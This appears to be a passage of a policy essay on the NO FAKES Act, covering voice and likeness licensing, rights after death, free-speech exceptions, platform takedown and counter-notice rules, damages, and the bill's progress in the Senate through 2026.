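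The enforcement problem is real, but it doesn't justify transferring the right to an artist's voice. A lawyer can send a complaint for a client without owning the client's voice, and a label can do the same with written permission. Under the 2026 bill, any company with an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services, or an exclusive license to distribute the artist's recordings, may send takedown notices and sue in its own name without that permission.

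That leaves the argument from choice, which is better. Adults sell valuable things all the time, and twigs told the senators that artists should be able to sign such contracts if they want to. But a new artist has little power to negotiate with a major label. Crabtree-Ireland gave the example of a 21-year-old who signs away their voice for 50 or 60 years and can never renegotiate. He suggested a limit of perhaps seven years, after the California rule that Olivia de Havilland used in the 1940s to escape her film contract with Warner Bros. (Record companies later won an exception to that rule, which lets them claim damages for albums an artist never delivered.)

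Ramsey wanted singers and actors to consent to each use separately, such as a single film, and suggested limits of one to five years. She worried that someone with a broad license could put a person into sexually explicit material and truthfully say it was authorized. Davies made a similar argument against treating identity as transferable property at all. Someone who has sold the rights to their voice can't object to what the buyer does with it, so the law could make offensive replicas more common.

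Jennifer Rothman had developed the theory behind these objections in a 2012 article, "The Inalienable Right of Publicity". She argued that a transferable right lets someone else own a person's identity and use it against them. If twigs transferred her right to a label, she would need the label's permission to use the AI version of her voice that she had built. Creditors might also seek the right. In 2006 Ron Goldman's family, which had won a wrongful-death judgment against O.J. Simpson, asked a California court for Simpson's publicity rights, but the judge refused.

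Rothman and Robert Post later divided publicity law into four interests, which Ramsey lists as performance, commercial value, control and dignity. A singer can sensibly sell the commercial value of her voice. A single property right would also transfer her interest in not being humiliated to the buyer, which is much harder to justify.

The advocacy group Public Knowledge has argued that the bill favors the entertainment industry. There is some support for that criticism, since the bill lets record companies sue but gives no similar right to an actor's agency or a teenager's school. Still, unions and groups that help victims of sexual abuse have also endorsed the 2026 bill, and the industry did not get the terms Kyncl asked for on transferring the right.

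### Where the senators departed from Kyncl

The bill introduced in 2024 barred people from transferring the right during their lives and limited licenses to ten years. PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* lists the same ten-year limit in the next version, with a five-year limit for minors, whose licenses need a court's approval and end when they turn 18. The 2026 bill keeps all these rules and also requires a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.

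In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee strengthened the protection. Its amended text bars involuntary transfers through bankruptcy, debt collection or a court order, which answers one of Davies's complaints. It also requires living adults to sign their own licenses, whereas the earlier text allowed a representative to sign for them.

The limits are looser than they look, for four reasons:

- A license can be exclusive and cover the whole right. For ten years that would work much like a transfer, and nothing stops the two sides from signing another one afterward.
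- Replicas made under a license can stay in use after it expires, if its terms allow. A label could release a cloned vocal in the ninth year and go on selling it.
- The limits on length and the rules on wording do not apply where a union agreement on digital replicas governs the license. SAG-AFTRA already has AI terms with the major record companies, so many of Warner's singers may have to rely on their union for a time limit.
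- The bill imposes no liability for conduct that a contract from before its enactment covers. The likeness clauses that Kyncl described in 2024 would keep whatever force they have now.

California and New York have approached the problem through contract law. Both now refuse to enforce certain clauses that let a replica replace a performer's work if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer.

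The witnesses at the hearing disagreed most sharply about protection after death. Crabtree-Ireland thought even the draft's 70 years was too short. He said each person is unique and families should be able to benefit from a lifetime's work forever. Kyncl agreed with him "100%". Sheffner saw no case for any right after death in films and songs, because the best constitutional argument for the law is that it protects performers' jobs, and that reason no longer applies once a performer has died. Ramsey thought a long term could suit a ban on deceptive or sexually explicit replicas, but that a right to perform should end when the performer dies.

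The senators chose a compromise that resembles Tennessee's law. Under the 2026 bill, heirs hold the right for ten years after the death and can then renew it for five years at a time if they show recent, authorized public use of the voice or likeness. The right ends no later than 70 years after death. For most ordinary people it should expire after ten years, since their families will have no commercial use to show.

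The committee's amendment made renewal very easy for recording artists, because having a recognizable recording on sale counts as active use. Édith Piaf, whose voice Warner was recreating with her estate, died in 1963. Her recordings are still on sale, so her heirs could register the right and keep it until 2033 if they file on time.

Tennessee's right does not expire while commercial use continues, and the federal bill preserves older state claims over digital replicas. The heirs of a Tennessee singer could therefore keep a state right after the federal one expires, which is close to the perpetual protection Kyncl wanted. He endorsed the 2026 bill when the sponsors introduced it, although it bars the outright transfers he had defended two years earlier.

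## Free speech and the liability of platforms

Kyncl argued briefly about free speech, writing that AI "can put words in your mouth" and make you say things you don't believe, and that "That's not freedom of speech." He wanted the law to respect the First Amendment and go no further. According to Iyer's transcript, he told Senator Klobuchar that he valued free speech more than most people because he had grown up without it, and that a law within existing limits would not reduce it.

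His argument works well against deception. The deepfake of Crabtree-Ireland misled union members about what their negotiator thought of the contract, and the First Amendment does not protect fraud. But satirists have long invented speech for real people. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a fake interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, and in 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Falwell's award for emotional distress.

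A voice clone can also mislead nobody. For example, a fan might post a sea shanty in twigs's voice under the title "AI cover, not really twigs". The 2023 draft covered such a clone and did not accept the label as a defense. Ramsey thought the draft could lawfully restrict fraud, misleading advertising and obscene deepfakes. She objected that it also covered speech like the shanty, which the government needs a much better reason to restrict.

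### *Forrest Gump* and the cost of unclear exceptions

Sheffner's example at the hearing was *Forrest Gump*, the 1994 film in which a fictional character played by Tom Hanks meets Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. The filmmakers used the digital tools of the time to make the presidents talk with him, and they did not need consent from the presidents' heirs.

A federal law requiring that consent would have been a content-based regulation of speech, because a judge would have to look at what a scene shows to know whether the law applied. The law would have prohibited a scene with Kennedy made without consent but allowed the same scene with an invented president. Courts presume that such a law is unconstitutional when it restricts films, songs or news. To overcome that presumption, the government has to pass strict scrutiny by proving that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts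 no more speech than necessary. By Sheffner's reasoning, protecting performers' jobs could be a compelling interest, but it doesn't justify a rule about Kennedy, who was not a performer and had been dead for some thirty years.

A court could also strike down the law for overbreadth. A person who challenges a law usually has to show that it is unconstitutional in their own case, but in free-speech cases a court can strike down the whole law if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may lawfully restrict. Someone who posted a deceptive clone of twigs might therefore escape liability because the same law also banned films like *Forrest Gump*.

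Kyncl's request for a law that goes no further than the First Amendment is less helpful than it sounds. As Coons pointed out, the First Amendment applies whether a bill mentions it or not. If the exceptions only repeat what the Constitution already protects, filmmakers have to learn in court what they may make. Sheffner said that some would drop their projects rather than spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars under that uncertainty. They also had few rulings to guide them. In *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis*, Sheffner (2024) wrote that the studios knew of no case under the New York and Louisiana laws on replicas in films and songs.

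Kyncl's worry about loopholes was reasonable, though. Coons asked what would remain of the right if everything involving a celebrity counted as newsworthy. Sheffner was willing to exclude deceptive uses from the exceptions. Ramsey suggested a similar limit for replicas likely to mislead a reasonable person about who is speaking. FKA twigs thought replicas in biographical films could also mislead audiences. Audiences know that an actor is interpreting a role, she said, but a film with her own face and voice would look like "the equivalent of an autobiography rather than a biography".

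Crabtree-Ireland argued that the person copied also has speech interests. People should be free to associate themselves with ideas they hold and distance themselves from ideas they reject, and a deepfake takes that choice away. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private person who makes a deepfake doesn't violate it. But his argument helps explain why Congress might have a compelling interest in stopping a convincing fake, even one that costs the victim no money. It applies much less to the shanty, because listeners know it is not hers.

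Ramsey proposed to replace the single right with three separate claims:

- **Deceptive impersonation.** A clear label could defeat this claim, because it removes the confusion.
- **Sexually explicit deepfakes.** A label would be no defense, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the image.
- **Replacement of a performance.** This would cover a song or film role that the person would typically have performed in real life.

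Each claim would have its own exceptions. The shanty would raise only the third claim, so a court could ask directly whether it competes with twigs's work. Congress has since addressed the second claim separately in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The NO FAKES Act still proposes a single right for everything else.

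### What the witnesses wanted from platforms

In his written statement, Kyncl says that Section 230 should not shield the creators of unauthorized deepfakes. It generally doesn't now, because they made the material themselves. Classifying the new right as intellectual property would matter mainly for platforms, which would lose Section 230's protection against claims under that right.

Kyncl had asked for consequences for platforms that knowingly facilitate violations, but he was milder when Senator Blackburn asked whether platforms should be responsible for the fakes they continue to distribute. He said everyone should first work out the conditions platforms must meet, and platforms that fail to meet them should then be liable. He called this "the detailed work that needs to happen" and did not specify the conditions.

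The other witnesses were more specific. Barnett wanted platforms to remove unauthorized deepfakes immediately. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, Crabtree-Ireland (2024) asked for "notice and stay down", under which removed material cannot return. He opposed counter-notices, formal replies in which uploaders say their material was lawful. When his union complained about copies of its own videos, users often sent baseless counter-notices, betting that the union would not pay for a lawsuit.

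Ramsey thought counter-notices were essential. She said an impostor could complain about the real person's account, and a platform trying to avoid liability would automatically take the account down. Sheffner was open to notice and takedown but did not want to copy the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's version, which the Copyright Office had found out of balance. He also expected people to use complaints against posts that were merely unflattering.

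Davies preferred no liability for streaming services. Failing that, he asked in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Graham Davies* (2024) that a service be liable only if it actually knew the material was on its site and was unlawful, and that it have complete immunity if it removed the material after a complaint. He wrote that a complaint alone should not prove knowledge, because that would let the complainant decide what is legal. The objection is fair, but under his proposal a service could receive a detailed complaint from twigs, decline to investigate and then say it never knew.

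### How the bill changed

The senators introduced the bill on July 31, 2024, three months after the hearing. It now included a notice-and-takedown process, and it protected the makers of general-purpose AI tools from liability for what users did with them. The April 2025 version also required platforms to block new uploads of material they had already removed, and platforms could be subpoenaed for the identity of anonymous uploaders. According to PolicyRisk, platforms that ignored their duties under that version could owe damages of up to $750,000 per work.

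Earlier versions of the bill gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, as Manatt recounts, and open-internet groups complained about the omission. In May 2026 the sponsors added a counter-notice, which the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn presented as better protection for free speech. The same revision exempted libraries, archives and research institutions and adjusted the rules for music streaming.

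Over these two years, the bill gained support from companies it would regulate. OpenAI and the Motion Picture Association endorsed it in July 2024, and YouTube did so in April 2025. A YouTube executive testified in favor of it at a second hearing that May. By June 2026, its supporters included Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026).

The text goes a long way toward explaining why. The version that the Judiciary Committee approved in June 2026, published by the U.S. Senate, no longer treats making a replica as an offense. Someone has to distribute it or otherwise make it available to the public. An AI company is liable for its tool only if the tool

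- is primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specific people;
- has little other commercial use; or
- is marketed for that purpose.

An app sold as a "Drake voice generator" could break the rule, but a general voice-cloning app would not, even if its owner knew that some customers were cloning Drake. The rule therefore favors OpenAI, and it is narrower than Kyncl's request to penalize developers who knowingly facilitate violations.

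The studios got written exceptions that let filmmakers portray a real person in a documentary, historical or biographical manner, with "some degree of fictionalization", unless the replica creates a false impression that the work is an authentic one in which the person took part. *Forrest Gump* would probably qualify, since viewers know that Kennedy never met Forrest. A film biography of twigs that cloned her face and voice would be less certain to qualify, which partly answers her complaint. Other exceptions cover news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. None of the exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas, so Ramsey's distinction still holds in that respect.

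In other respects the bill is broader than the 2023 draft. It covers still images, and a replica need only be "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" rather than nearly indistinguishable from the person. A disclaimer is still no defense, so the fan's shanty remains covered unless a court accepts it as parody or commentary.

### What happens after a complaint

Suppose a comedian uploads a parody in FKA twigs's voice to YouTube. Warner, as her record company, can send an electronically signed complaint stating its good-faith belief that the parody is unauthorized and no exception applies. YouTube keeps its immunity if it removes the video as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. It must also remove later uploads that match the video's digital fingerprint.

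The comedian can send a counter-notice, but must sign it by hand in front of a notary. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* points out that an electronic signature is enough in a copyright dispute. The comedian must also explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, supply an address that YouTube passes on to Warner, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.

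The bill lets a platform choose whether to restore material after a counter-notice. If the platform "opts to" restore it, it must wait at least 14 days, but has no deadline after that. YouTube could therefore receive a valid counter-notice, leave the material down and keep its immunity. Holland & Knight overstate the requirement when they describe the material as going back up if nobody sues within 14 days.

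The damages also give platforms a reason to remove first. An injured person can claim actual losses plus the violator's profits, or the following amounts if they are higher:

| Who is liable for the replica | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
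| A platform that did not | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

If each play counts as a transmission, a platform in the last row reaches the maximum after 150 plays of one song. Under one clause, platforms that have registered an agent to receive complaints owe only actual damages if they reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. The clause doesn't mention a reasonable belief that the material was parody. YouTube would therefore have some protection if it mistook a clone for a human impressionist, but apparently none if it recognized the clone and wrongly believed it was parody.

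Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a complaint or counter-notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This penalty should deter careless mass complaints from a company like Warner, but it will do less for a comedian, who would have to find a lawyer and sue to collect it.

Davies got more for the streaming services than YouTube did. When a song arrives through a distributor rather than an ordinary user, the service seems to be liable only if it actually knows, or willfully avoids knowing, that the voice is unauthorized. Under the bill, commercial suppliers of such songs can also be sued, which moves liability toward the source, as Davies wanted.

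The rules for individuals are also milder than in 2023. The 2023 draft would have made a fan liable for producing an AI song in FKA twigs's voice even if they honestly believed she allowed it, and that liability is gone. The committee also protected people who generate a voice that resembles a real person's by coincidence, provided the real person is not publicly known or their voice has no commercial value.

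The fingerprint rule is the weak point for Kyncl. It covers further copies of a song already reported, but not a new song in the same cloned voice, and platforms have no general duty to look for one. Warner would gain a legal right to back each complaint but would still have to find every new fake itself, so much of the "whack-a-mole" he described to the senators would continue. The sponsors had good reason not to require platforms to detect voices, because that would cause more wrongful removals.

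### The critics and Senator Cruz

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the 2025 version of the bill would push platforms into crude filtering and let people unmask anonymous critics just by making an accusation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, has also opposed the bill as a threat to protected expression.

The sponsors answer part of the criticism by pointing to the exceptions, the penalties for false complaints and the counter-notice. The definition of a fingerprint requires near certainty that different material will not match, so the filtering should be fairly precise. But to subpoena the name of the person who posted the material, a complainant needs only a copy of the complaint and a sworn declaration that the name is wanted to protect rights under the law. If the papers are in order, a court clerk must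 issue the subpoena, without a judge first deciding whether the material was parody. An anonymous satirist could therefore be identified even if the satire was lawful.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The vote was unanimous, but CyberScoop reported that some senators shared the outside groups' fear that powerful people would use the law to silence speech.

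On September 30, Blackburn tried to move the bill forward on the Senate floor, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico, describes a long-running dispute between the two over how to regulate AI. In 2025 they clashed over a proposal Cruz backed to restrain state AI laws. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

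Cruz objected again on November 17. A single objection stops the Senate from passing a bill by unanimous consent, its shortcut for measures nobody opposes. The sponsors can still ask for a normal debate and vote, but that takes floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate. They have little time left, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses.
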